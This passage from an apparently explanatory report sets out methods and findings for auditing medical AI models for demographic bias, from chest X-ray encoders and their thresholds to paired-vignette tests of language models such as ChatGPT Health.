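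The meaning of a result always depends on how common the disease is. With a sensitivity of 0.84 and a false positive rate of 0.16, 78% of flagged patients have the disease if 40% of all patients have it, but only 37% do if 10% have it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that women and younger patients had higher underdiagnosis rates, yet among patients whom the model classified as healthy, the share who were actually ill tended to be lower in these groups. When disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can equalise this share and both the false positive and false negative rates across the groups. The auditor has to choose a measure that fits the model's intended use.

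### When the labels are wrong

Errors in the recorded diagnoses are harder to correct. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, but doctors overlooked the disease in 20 of group B's sick patients and recorded them as healthy. A fair model detects 90% of sick patients in both groups, including 18 of those 20. An unfair model does equally well in group A but has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes in group B, where it misses all 20 overlooked patients and detects 72 of the other 80. Both models wrongly flag 10 of the 100 healthy patients in each group.

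| Measure | Group A, either model | Group B, fair model | Group B, unfair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True false positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate according to the records | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Measured against the records, the fair model appears to raise too many false alarms in group B, while the unfair one appears almost equally accurate in both groups. Bernhardt and colleagues warned of this problem because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random, so any systematic errors in the training labels would also be in the test labels.

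They also saw a contradiction in the original study. Readers can trust the measured gaps only if the test labels are largely correct in every group. But then the training labels, which come from the same source, would be largely correct too, and the models could not have learned to underdiagnose from them. This is a good objection to one explanation of the gaps, but the gaps could still be real and come from age or from differences in how disease appears on the images.

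Ordinary labelling errors add to the uncertainty. On CheXpert's "no finding" label, the labelling software's F1 score against radiologists' annotations was only 0.76 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, with a maximum of 1). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that the software might be less accurate for some groups. In the comparison by Khosravi and colleagues, using labels from a language model shrank the racial gaps by about a fifth.

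Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news article in *The Pathologist*, that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of the criticisms, including those about disease frequency and labelling software. They maintained that developers must address the biases in the data before hospitals use such models.

### What test-set resampling can correct

Resampling the test set so that patient groups match in characteristics such as age and disease frequency makes the groups more comparable. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) tried this on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, an earlier version of their paper on algorithmic encoding. Before resampling, Black patients' false positive rate for "no finding" exceeded the overall target of 0.20 by 3 percentage points in CheXpert and 5 in MIMIC-CXR. Afterwards,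 the rate was close to 0.20 in every group. For pleural effusion, however, Black patients still had lower sensitivity and a lower false positive rate in both datasets, and a lower AUROC in CheXpert.

Differences in age and disease frequency therefore seem to largely explain the "no finding" gaps, but not the effusion gap. Glocker and colleagues used the same resampling method in their audit of Google's encoder, so differences in average age or effusion frequency are unlikely to explain the effusion gap they found there.

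Resampling can only balance what the dataset records, so it can't match patients by disease severity unless someone has recorded it. A resampled image keeps its original label, even if that label is wrong. Repeating images adds no new patients to a small group. Resampling also can't restore patients whom the comparison left out. In MIMIC-CXR, about 100,000 radiographs have no recorded race because, according to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the hospital collected it only for patients admitted to intensive care.

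Resampling a test set so that patient groups match on a trait such as age also changes what the gap between them measures. Suppose a model misses 30% of sick patients under 50 and 20% of older ones, regardless of race. If 60% of one racial group's sick patients are under 50, compared with 30% of another's, the model misses 26% of the first group's cases and 23% of the second's. Matching the groups by age removes the gap, which shows that age explains it. But the model still misses a larger share of the first group's cases at the hospital, so an auditor should report both the matched and unmatched results.

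### Separate thresholds for different groups

A gap that remains after these checks shows that the system, at its current threshold, makes a particular error more often for one group of the hospital's patients. The hospital has reason to act on the gap even if nobody knows whether the encoder, the head or the training labels caused it. If the groups' AUROCs are similar, a natural first step is to test a separate threshold for each group.

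An auditor can do this without the model's weights, given the scores, diagnoses and recorded groups of enough patients. They can choose thresholds using some of the patients and calculate the error rates for the rest. In the first worked example, lowering group B's threshold from 1 to 0.5 would equalise the error rates. If 100 of 1,000 patients in group B had the disease, the change would detect 15 more cases but raise about 83 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed case and the risks of follow-up tests. If doctors have underdiagnosed a group, thresholds based on their records may equalise the wrong error rates.

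Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise further objections. Four racial groups, two sexes and four age bands would already require 32 thresholds, some based on very few patients. Self-reported race has unclear boundaries and can change with a person's circumstances. And when no pair of thresholds gives two groups the same sensitivity and false positive rate, equalising both means deliberately making the model worse for one group. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), which studied rare findings on chest X-rays, reports that a threshold-aware audit could reduce missed cases in patient subgroups. But many cases remained undetected, and the paper recommends the method for measuring unfairness rather than as a remedy ready for clinical use.

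Hospitals may be able to reduce a racial gap without using race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite results from a study by Lotter that set separate thresholds for different X-ray views. In a model trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR, this cut the racial gap in sensitivity from 0.077 to 0.042 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.092 to 0.079.

Anti-discrimination law may also restrict thresholds based on race itself, even when their purpose is to equalise missed disease, because two patients with identical scores could get different results based on their recorded race. Whether it does may depend on the country and the attribute, since medicine has long used different reference ranges for different ages and sexes. A hospital would need to settle the legal question before adopting such thresholds, and decide what to do when a patient's race is unknown.

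## What can be tested when the model returns only answers?

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires a score for every patient, but many of the AI systems that people consult about their health return only text. These systems are large language models and multimodal models, which also accept images. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' medical questions. People can also ask general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The companies keep the weights closed and give users no embeddings to probe.

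Auditors still control the question, so they can describe a patient, change only the stated sex, race, income or housing status, and see whether the recommendation changes. The same test works on open models, and several of the audits below include them.

### How a paired-vignette test works

The auditor starts with a vignette, a short description of a case. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, wrote one about a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the left flank, vomiting and blood in the urine. They asked each model to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and choose a type of painkiller. The patient is a White man in one version and a Black woman in another, with the rest of the text unchanged. The auditor sends each version several times, each in a new conversation, and repeats this with many other vignettes.

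For a yes-or-no recommendation, such as a strong opioid, the estimated demographic effect is

D = (1/n) Σ (q_i − r_i),

where n is the number of vignettes, q_i is the share of "yes" answers to vignette i for the group of interest, and r_i is the share for the reference group. Both patients in a pair have the same illness, so differences in severity, which complicate comparisons of real patients, cancel out. Just as image audits should resample patients rather than images, the confidence interval here should come from resampling vignettes rather than answers.

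Many audits instead report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the recommendation changes. This can mislead, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 vignettes, a model recommends an opioid with probability 0.5 if the patient is White and 0.4 if the patient is Black. With one answer per version, the expected results are:

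| Opioid for White patient | Opioid for Black patient | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 200 |
| Yes | No | 300 |
| No | Yes | 200 |
| No | No | 300 |

The flip rate is 50%, but the two answers would differ just as often if the auditor sent the White version twice, so judging by the flip rate alone, race appears to have no effect. The effect shows in the direction of the changes. If race had no effect, the 500 changed pairs should split about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 300 to 200. The estimate D is −0.10. With only 100 vignettes, the expected split would be 30 to 20, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time.

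Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general formula. If f_A and f_B are the rates at which the model disagrees with itself on each version, and δ is the difference in probability between them, then

expected flip rate = (f_A + f_B)/2 + δ².

In the example, this is (0.50 + 0.48)/2 + 0.01 = 0.50. Because the difference in treatment is squared, a ten-point difference adds only one point to the flip rate.

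Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 vignettes ten times each on a small Claude model, without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs, from 2.2% for transfer to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero eliminated the variation in three of four models run on the team's own computer. Decisions from a model on a company's servers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons.

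### From GPT-4 to the audits of 2026

In an early audit in 2024, Zack and colleagues reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote stereotyped patient cases and misrepresented how often conditions occur in different demographic groups.

A study by Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave each case 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients. Some models also recommended more care, particularly mental health evaluations, because of a patient's demographics rather than medical need. Random variation is unlikely to explain the income result, since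 it pushes individual answers in both directions and largely cancels out over 1,000 cases.

Young and Matthews's earlier audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), changed the patient's sex and asked five models how urgently the emergency department should treat the patient. The flip rate, or how often the rating changed, was almost the same for DeepSeek-V3.1 (12.0%) and Mistral-Small-3.2 (12.7%). But when DeepSeek's rating changed, the woman received the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man, while Mistral's ratio was nearly balanced at 0.92. Nemotron-3-Super had by far the highest flip rate, 43.8%, but only a weak tendency in one direction. Ranking the models by flip rate would therefore put DeepSeek in the middle, even though it had the strongest bias against women.

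Of these audits, the pain study from November 2026 accounts for random variation most carefully. Young and Matthews collected 58,080 responses from 17 models, some of them in several configurations. The closed models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small, cheap models rather than their developers' strongest. The main test used 50 vignettes written by a clinician, with patients of four races and two sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men was significant after correction across the full set. Six were significant under a less strict correction within each configuration, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered a Black patient an opioid more often.

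On the clinician's vignettes, equivalence tests ruled out gaps in pain ratings of more than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons, which is good evidence that the ratings were nearly equal. The evidence on opioids is weaker. The tests ruled out gaps of more than 10 percentage points in the share of patients offered an opioid in 229 comparisons, but gaps of more than 5 points in only 170.

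The choice of model affected recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White male patients, the share of responses that recommended the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Even copies of the same model differed. A compressed copy of Google's open model Gemma 3, run locally, recommended the higher dose in 6% of responses, while a more precise copy hosted by a company recommended it in 31%. The two copies also ran on different software with different prompt templates, so compression may not be the cause. A hospital therefore can't assume that an audit of one installation applies to another.

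The pain study did not test income, so it doesn't contradict Omar and colleagues' findings on it. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that found harmful changes in priority when a vignette mentioned homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not when the patient's race, language or insurance changed. Other models have shown different patterns. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which covers three Chinese models, reports that Qwen gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication.

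### An audit of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the consumer product itself, begun two days after its launch. The team sent 60 vignettes in 16 versions each, for 960 responses. The versions varied race, sex, barriers to care such as lack of transport, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Three physicians had decided how urgently each patient needed care.

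The study attracted attention because ChatGPT Health advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. Those emergencies came from only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

Race and sex had no significant effect. In vignettes whose single correct answer was urgent or emergency care, the advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for White patients. But the data are compatible with anything from an 8-percentage-point disadvantage for White patients to a 14-percentage-point disadvantage for Black patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty rules out a firm conclusion about equity, but elsewhere they overstate the result by describing the product as showing "resistance to sociodemographic biases".

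A racial gap in a single case can also look more alarming than it is. When the ketoacidosis vignette included test results, the advice was not urgent enough in four of eight responses for Black patients and one of eight for White patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The team ran each version only once, so they could not measure how often the product gave different answers to the same prompt.

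### How the wording can create or hide a gap

The auditor must also choose a comparison for each group. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the prompts stated race for Black patients but not for White patients, so the comparison combined the effect of being Black with the effect of mentioning race at all. The open-model audit *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) similarly added one phrase, such as "Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", to a vignette with no background information. A safer design labels every version or adds a control with an irrelevant phrase of similar length.

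Explicit labels may also make a model answer more cautiously, since developers train models to be careful about race and sex. Young and Matthews therefore repeated their tests with names instead of labels. In a preliminary study, Gemma 3 rated the pain of "Greg Baker" lower than that of any other name, while "Todd Walsh" received ordinary ratings. Each group needs several names, because if "Greg Baker" had been the only name used for White men, the model would have seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher.

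Some vignettes prevent bias from appearing. When Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. The answer format can also hide a demographic gap if it makes a model right or wrong every time. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. It recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose one of four letters and 25 times when it could answer freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 0 and 25.

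Free text can also score worse than the original format. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the four emergency vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of responses in the original format and 50% in free text. Every such free-text answer recommended same-day care, which the scorers had to count as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no same-day option. An auditor should therefore test more than one format. The team had no access to ChatGPT Health in their region, so these results don't directly correct the original study.

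### When different advice is correct

A recommendation that changes with the patient's demographics is not necessarily wrong. A doctor who sees a 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain will usually order a pregnancy test, and a model that did the same for a man would be wrong. Age affects many decisions about screening and drug doses. Housing can also matter, because a patient with nowhere to recover may need to stay in the hospital when another patient with the same illness could go home.

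Auditors usually solve this by asking clinicians for reference answers. For decisions that may properly depend on age or sex, the clinicians should write a separate answer for each version of the vignette, ideally without seeing the other versions. The auditor can then compare error rates instead of raw recommendations. If the reference answers are a pregnancy test for the woman and none for the man, a model that matches both has made no error, even though its recommendation changed.

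Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same reference answer for all 16 versions of a vignette, which is reasonable for emergencies such as severe asthma. Their three physicians agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). For half of the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. This avoids penalising a model for a legitimate judgement, but it can hide unequal treatment. If both "emergency department now" and "a doctor within 24–48 hours" are acceptable, a model could give every White patient the first answer and every Black patient the second, and all its answers would be marked correct.

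Bellibatlu and colleagues propose separately counting changes that fall within the acceptable range. They also specify in advance which differences would be clinically defensible. The method has produced no results yet because clinicians have not finished setting the ranges.

The width of the range of levels counted as acceptable affects a model's score even when an audit does not compare groups. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the exact reference level in 77% of responses and an acceptable level in 89%.

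Reference answers can also be too uniform. In all 50 of the clinician's pain vignettes, the reference answer was to offer an opioid at the low dose. A model that always gave that answer would score perfectly, so agreement with the reference shows little about clinical judgement.

### Why images are harder to swap

In a written vignette, the auditor can replace "White" with "Black" and leave the symptoms alone, but a radiograph contains no such word to replace. Sex affects the breasts, the rib cage and the size of the heart, and nobody knows exactly which features allow networks to recognise race. The auditor also can't check an edited radiograph against a real one of the same patient as a member of another group, because none exists.

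The auditor could keep the radiograph and change only the accompanying text, for example from "60-year-old man" to "60-year-old woman". This tests whether the model responds to the stated sex, but not whether it uses the sex visible in the image. The text will also contradict the image in one of the two versions.

Another option is to edit the image with a generative model, but this can introduce artefacts. Suppose a model gives a man's original radiograph a score of 0.70 for pleural effusion, and the score falls to 0.60 after software makes the chest look female. The score may have fallen because the software blurred the edge of the fluid. To check, the auditor can run the original image through the same software, set to keep the patient male. If the score falls to 0.62, most of the drop comes from the processing and at most 0.02 from the change of sex. Even that 0.02 may come from artefacts,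 because changing the sex is a larger edit and may leave more of them.

Auditors can also generate entirely new images. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) adapted an image generator to produce chest CT images for a requested sex, age group and COVID-19 status, then used the images to test COVID-19 classifiers in ten groups defined by age and sex. The groups ranked in the same order by sensitivity on the synthetic images as on a large set of real ones. For groups with few patients, the synthetic images gave better estimates than a small real test set.

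That could help where real patients are scarce, but the images did not reliably show what the team had requested. A separate classifier recognised the intended sex in 84% of them but the intended age group in only 37% (guessing would give 20%). The comparison with real images also favoured the generator, because it had trained on about 72% of the pool from which the team drew the large real set. The method compares groups rather than two versions of one person, because each synthetic image shows a different imaginary patient.

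For image models, the most dependable output-only test is to submit real images from patients with known diagnoses and demographics and compare error rates between groups.

### What the answers leave hidden

A multimodal model may refuse to name a patient's race from a radiograph because the developer trained it to decline or because a filter blocked the reply. Its image encoder can still represent race, and its diagnoses can still depend on it. CheXzero's features, for example, contained racial information that the model had never been asked to report. Without access to the embeddings, an auditor can't run a probe to test whether they encode race.

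Output-only tests also can't show which part of a product caused a result. Companies often add hidden instructions to the user's message and run separate filters on the conversation. ChatGPT Health, for instance, can display a banner with a crisis helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with a vignette about a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it added normal test results. The team could document this inconsistency but couldn't tell what caused it. Likewise, if a product treats groups equally, the underlying model may be unbiased, or a hidden instruction may be suppressing a bias that would reappear in another product built on the same model.

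Developers can change any of these parts without notice. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and their results may not hold for later versions. A service can also vary within a single test. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent 400 requests to a hosted model, the service returned 48 different identifiers for the system handling them.

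An audit report should give the test dates, the exact prompts and whatever the provider discloses about the version and settings. To find out whether a product has changed, the auditor can resend the same vignettes later and check whether the new answers differ from the original ones by more than repeated answers differed from each other on the original date. It also helps to keep some vignettes unpublished. Ramaswamy and colleagues released all of theirs, which lets others check the work but also means that future models may train on them.

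## Can downstream results reveal what pretraining did?

An auditor with embedding access trains the head and chooses the threshold, but receives a finished encoder. If patient groups get unequal results, the auditor can measure the gap without knowing whether the developer's pretraining caused it.

### The missing comparison

A gap between patient groups depends on at least seven things: the pretraining data (D), the pretraining objective, meaning the task from which the encoder learns (O), the network's architecture (A), the head (H), the diagnostic labels (L), the threshold (t) and the test patients (P). In short,

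gap = G(D, O, A, H, L, t, P).

The effect of the pretraining data is the difference between two such gaps,

effect = G(D, O, A, H, L, t, P) − G(D′, O, A, H, L, t, P),

where D′ is a different pretraining dataset and everything else stays the same. An outsider can measure the gap for D. The gap for D′ belongs to a model that the developer may never have trained. Changing the head, labels, threshold or patients shows how much those matter for the existing encoder, but it doesn't supply the missing number.

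The effect also depends on the choice of D′, the alternative pretraining dataset. The same encoder might look fair compared with one pretrained only on data from men, but unfair compared with one pretrained on a balanced dataset. The claim that pretraining caused a gap therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies D′.

Very different pretraining can lead to the same audit result. Suppose an encoder returns a single feature for pleural effusion, and this feature averages 0 among healthy patients in both group A and group B. Among patients with an effusion, it averages 2 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The standard deviation is 1 throughout. At a threshold of 1, the system misses 16 of every 100 effusions in group A and 31 of every 100 in group B.

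One developer could have produced this encoder by training almost entirely on images from group A, so that it learned group B's signs of disease poorly. Another could have used equal numbers of images from both groups but left many of group B's effusions unlabeled. The embeddings would have the same distribution either way, so every probe, head and threshold would give the same results. But the first developer should collect more images from group B, while the second should correct the labels. The gap could also exist because effusions are fainter on group B's radiographs, in which case both remedies might fail to narrow it.

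Cen and Alur make a similar distinction for black-box tests. Auditors can firmly attribute the evidence to the system itself, but cannot use it to establish what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice.

### Twenty-two encoders and one that learned nothing

Researchers who train their own encoders can supply the missing comparison. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for chest radiographs, alongside their tests of nine public encoders. They pretrained 22 encoders, all starting from a small or medium version of DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder. Each then learned from MIMIC-CXR radiographs with one of three objectives:

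- **Self-supervised:** recognise two altered copies of the same radiograph as a pair.
- **Label-supervised:** predict 13 findings.
- **Image-report:** match each radiograph to the radiologist's report.

Twelve encoders covered every combination of objective, size and dataset. The dataset was either the full training set of 180,300 radiographs, in its natural racial mix, or a balanced subset with 5,576 images from each of five racial categories. Six more encoders repeated the small natural-mix runs with different random seeds, to show how much results vary by chance. For the remaining four, the team edited the reports, either deleting ages and 14 terms for sex and race or adding a sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age band.

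The team also included an untrained encoder with random weights. They tested all 23 encoders the same way as the public ones, with frozen weights and linear heads. The table shows the average of the racial gaps in false positive rates within MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

| Pretraining | Encoders | Heads with a significant gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural racial mix | 12 | 146 of 156 | 0.089 |
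| Race-balanced | 6 | 75 of 78 | 0.096 |
| Reports without demographic terms | 2 | 25 of 26 | 0.092 |
| Reports stating race, sex and age | 2 | 26 of 26 | 0.102 |
| None (random weights) | 1 | 13 of 13 | 0.093 |
| Public encoders | 9 | 114 of 117 | 0.092 |

The random encoder's gap was about as large as the others, so a gap of this size can arise without any pretraining. It could come from the images and labels used to train the heads, the threshold rule or the test patients, all of which these models share. An outsider who finds a racial gap of 0.09 in a closed encoder therefore can't conclude from that number alone that pretraining caused it.

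Equal gaps may still have different causes. The random encoder's heads presumably detect disease much less well, so they must produce more false alarms to reach the team's target of 80% sensitivity. If scores follow normal distributions, a head with an AUROC of 0.65 flags about 62 of every 100 patients without the finding, while one with an AUROC of 0.85 flags about 27. Nine more false alarms would be a modest relative increase for the weaker head but a large one for the stronger head. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that pretraining contributed to the trained encoders' gaps.

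Some changes to pretraining affected the gap. The team compared runs that differed in only one respect, using the same finding and the same test patients. With the natural racial mix, switching objectives significantly changed the gap in false positive rates in 19 to 30 of 52 pairs, depending on which two objectives were compared. The median change was 0.041, whereas runs that differed only in their random seed had a median spread of 0.013. The image-report objective had the smaller gap in 51 of the 54 significant changes involving it.

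Balancing the dataset by race significantly widened the gap in 7 of 78 pairs and significantly narrowed it in 8. Editing the reports made no significant difference in any of 52 pairs.

These comparisons have several limits:

- The matched runs pooled patients from different hospitals. Pooling had already enlarged the racial gaps of the public encoders, so the objective may partly have changed how the encoders handled differences between hospitals.
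- The balanced subset had only 27,880 images, 15% of the full set. Balance might have helped while the loss of data hurt. A random subset of the same size would have separated the two effects.
- The image-report encoders learned from text as well as images and followed a different learning-rate schedule, so the objective was not the only thing that changed.
- All 22 encoders had the same kind of start from DINOv3, which may have made them more alike than encoders trained from scratch.
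- Every head was linear and every encoder frozen. A more complex head, or fine-tuning, might exploit differences between encoders that a linear head can't use.

The random encoder partly answers the objection about DINOv3, since it did not start from those weights and had a similar gap anyway.

### Pretraining data that changed the gaps

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, came close to swapping D for D′ while holding the rest fixed. They used identical methods to pretrain encoders on two sets of 904,170 retinal photographs, one from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the other from a diabetes screening programme in Shanghai. Patients under 40 accounted for 1.5% of the London images and 28% of the Shanghai images, while patients over 70 accounted for 52% and 4%.

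The London and Shanghai encoders were about equally good overall at detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in London patients. But with a linear head, the Shanghai encoder's AUROC was 0.073 higher for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for patients over 70. Sex made little difference, and neither did ethnicity, even though everyone in the Shanghai set was Chinese and the London set was ethnically mixed.

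The two sets also differed in cameras and disease frequency, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of age. But age fairness improved when the team added synthetic images to fill in the missing ages, which makes age the most likely explanation. An outsider with only one of the encoders could have measured its age gap but not how much of the gap came from pretraining, and knowing the encoder's overall accuracy would not have helped.

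Ibrahim and colleagues used synthetic chest CT images both to test COVID-19 classifiers and for pretraining. They took a DenseNet-121 already trained on everyday photographs and pretrained it further on 40,000 synthetic images, 2,000 for each combination of sex, five age groups and COVID-19 status. They then fine-tuned it on 585 real images, 1% of the real training set.

They scored each of ten age-and-sex groups with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one no better than guessing.

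| Training | Average MCC | MCC in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Balanced synthetic images, then 585 real images | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The most useful comparison is with networks that the team pretrained on synthetic images matching the real data's demographics and disease frequency. These networks' MCC was roughly 0.12 lower than that of networks with balanced pretraining, however much real data was used for fine-tuning. The generator, network and fine-tuning method were the same, and the matched set was larger than the balanced one (58,499 images), so the composition of the pretraining data made a difference.

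The order of training mattered too. When the team mixed the 40,000 balanced images with 500 real ones in a single training run, the worst group's MCC was only 0.16. The result with matched images shows that the gain depended on both the schedule and the data, although Ibrahim and colleagues attribute it to the schedule rather than the data.

It is less clear which part of the balancing helped. Equal disease frequency may have mattered more than equal group sizes. Every age-and-sex group had as many synthetic images with COVID-19 as without, so the network could not learn that the disease was more common in some groups.

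The comparison with real data also overstates the synthetic method's advantage. The image generator had learned from 62,829 real scans, so the result relied on far more real data than the 585 images. According to the paper's description of its data, those scans also formed the test set for these experiments, so the synthetic images could have carried information about the test patients. Such a leak wouldn't easily explain why balanced images did better than matched ones, since both came from the same generator.

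The study did not examine race, but Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) did so using a similar method for chest radiographs in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They pretrained a network on 565,154 synthetic images with similar numbers of White, Black and Hispanic patients and somewhat fewer Asian patients, then fine-tuned it on 66,760 real images from MIMIC-CXR. Their baseline was pretrained on everyday photographs, then fine-tuned on the same real images.

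Pretraining on synthetic images narrowed the underdiagnosis gap between the best- and worst-served groups defined by sex and race from 0.260 to 0.210 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.123 to 0.099 on CheXpert. The AUROC gap on MIMIC-CXR stayed at 0.149. The team did not pretrain a network on synthetic images with the original racial mix, so the improvement could have come from having many more chest images rather than from racial balance.

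### How these results fit together

The synthetic-data results are consistent with the finding that a random encoder has a racial gap as large as a pretrained one, because pretraining can widen or narrow a gap that would exist without it.

The studies also differed in how much pretraining could influence the results. Lotfinia and colleagues trained their model heads on up to 100,000 labelled radiographs, while Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned on 585 images, so their network relied heavily on its pretraining. Age drove the retinal result, and it may affect how disease looks more than race does. The racial gaps in chest radiographs may come more from thresholds and from how hospitals take and label images.

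Finally, the worst-served group can do better without any change in the gap. If a model's AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.84 in one group and from 0.75 to 0.79 in another, the gap is still 0.05. Lotfinia and colleagues found something similar with the image-report objective. It significantly raised the lowest AUROC among the racial groups in 36 of 52 pairs when compared with the self-supervised objective, and in 40 of 52 when compared with the label-supervised objective. But none of their changes to pretraining significantly altered the racial gap in AUROC. An auditor who reports only gaps would miss this benefit.

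### When the test images were in the pretraining data

Even the measured gap may be misleading if the encoder has already learned from the test images. Lotfinia and colleagues found 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images (91%) on Microsoft's published list of the images used to train RAD-DINO. The matches included every test image from CheXpert and ChestX-ray14.

This kind of contamination can create a gap between groups if it affects them unequally. Suppose a system detects 80% of effusions on images that were in its encoder's pretraining data and 70% on new ones. If the pretraining data included 90% of group A's test images and 40% of group B's, the measured sensitivity would be 79% for group A and 74% for group B. At a new hospital, it would be 70% for both. Contamination could also hide a real gap if the pretraining data included a larger share of the test images from the group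 for which the system is less sensitive.

Lotfinia and colleagues knew about the overlap, so they could repeat their analysis without RAD-DINO and another encoder trained on the same collections. Of the remaining 91 models, 89 still had a significant racial gap in false positive rates within hospitals. Askari and Golnari kept RAD-DINO in their CheXpert study but treated its results as an upper bound for encoders specialised in chest X-rays, rather than as a test on entirely new data.

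If a developer withholds the list, outsiders can't make either adjustment with confidence. Testing on radiographs taken after the model's release avoids contamination and makes the measured gap more trustworthy, but it reveals nothing about which images the developer used.

### Can an outsider work out what was in the data?

An auditor could try to get around the secrecy by using membership inference to detect patients whose records went into pretraining. The attacks on diagnostic heads described earlier looked instead for patients in the heads' own training data.

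Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested whether an attack could identify people whose electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, were used to train an encoder. They pretrained four types of encoder on each of five public collections. Their embedding attack averaged each person's embeddings and measured the distance to the five nearest people known to be in the training data. The shorter the distance, the more likely the attack was to classify the person as a member of the training data.

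In two small collections, the attack perfectly separated members from non-members for both contrastive encoders, which learn to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same recording. In two larger collections, its AUC was only 0.66 to 0.69 for those encoders and 0.52 to 0.58 for the other two types. The attack's other detection rates in the small collections are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the perfect scores rest on only about seven members per test.

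All the non-members came from other collections, with different recording equipment and sampling rates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may therefore have distinguished equipment rather than people. The attack also needs confirmed members for comparison, which an auditor of a closed model may not have.

Results for health records are less promising. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) reports no clear separation between patients whose records were in the training data and those whose records were not, even when the test used 1,024 tokens (units of data) from a patient's history.

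Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, raise a more basic objection. To show that an attack's answer is reliable, an auditor needs its false positive rate:

FPR = Pr(the attack reports "member" | the developer trained the model without this record).

Estimating that probability requires comparison models trained without the record, which outsiders again lack. Testing the attack on records that are certainly new doesn't solve this, because new records may differ from old ones in other ways, as the electrocardiograms did.

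Zhang and colleagues describe some sound alternatives, one of which uses randomly chosen marks. Suppose a hospital picks one of 1,000 possible faint marks at random and adds it to its images before sharing them. A model that never trained on those images has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of responding most strongly to the hospital's mark when tested on all 1,000. If the model does respond most strongly to that mark, that is good evidence that the developer used the images. But the mark must not interfere with diagnosis, and the hospital has to add it before pretraining, so the method can't help with encoders that already exist.

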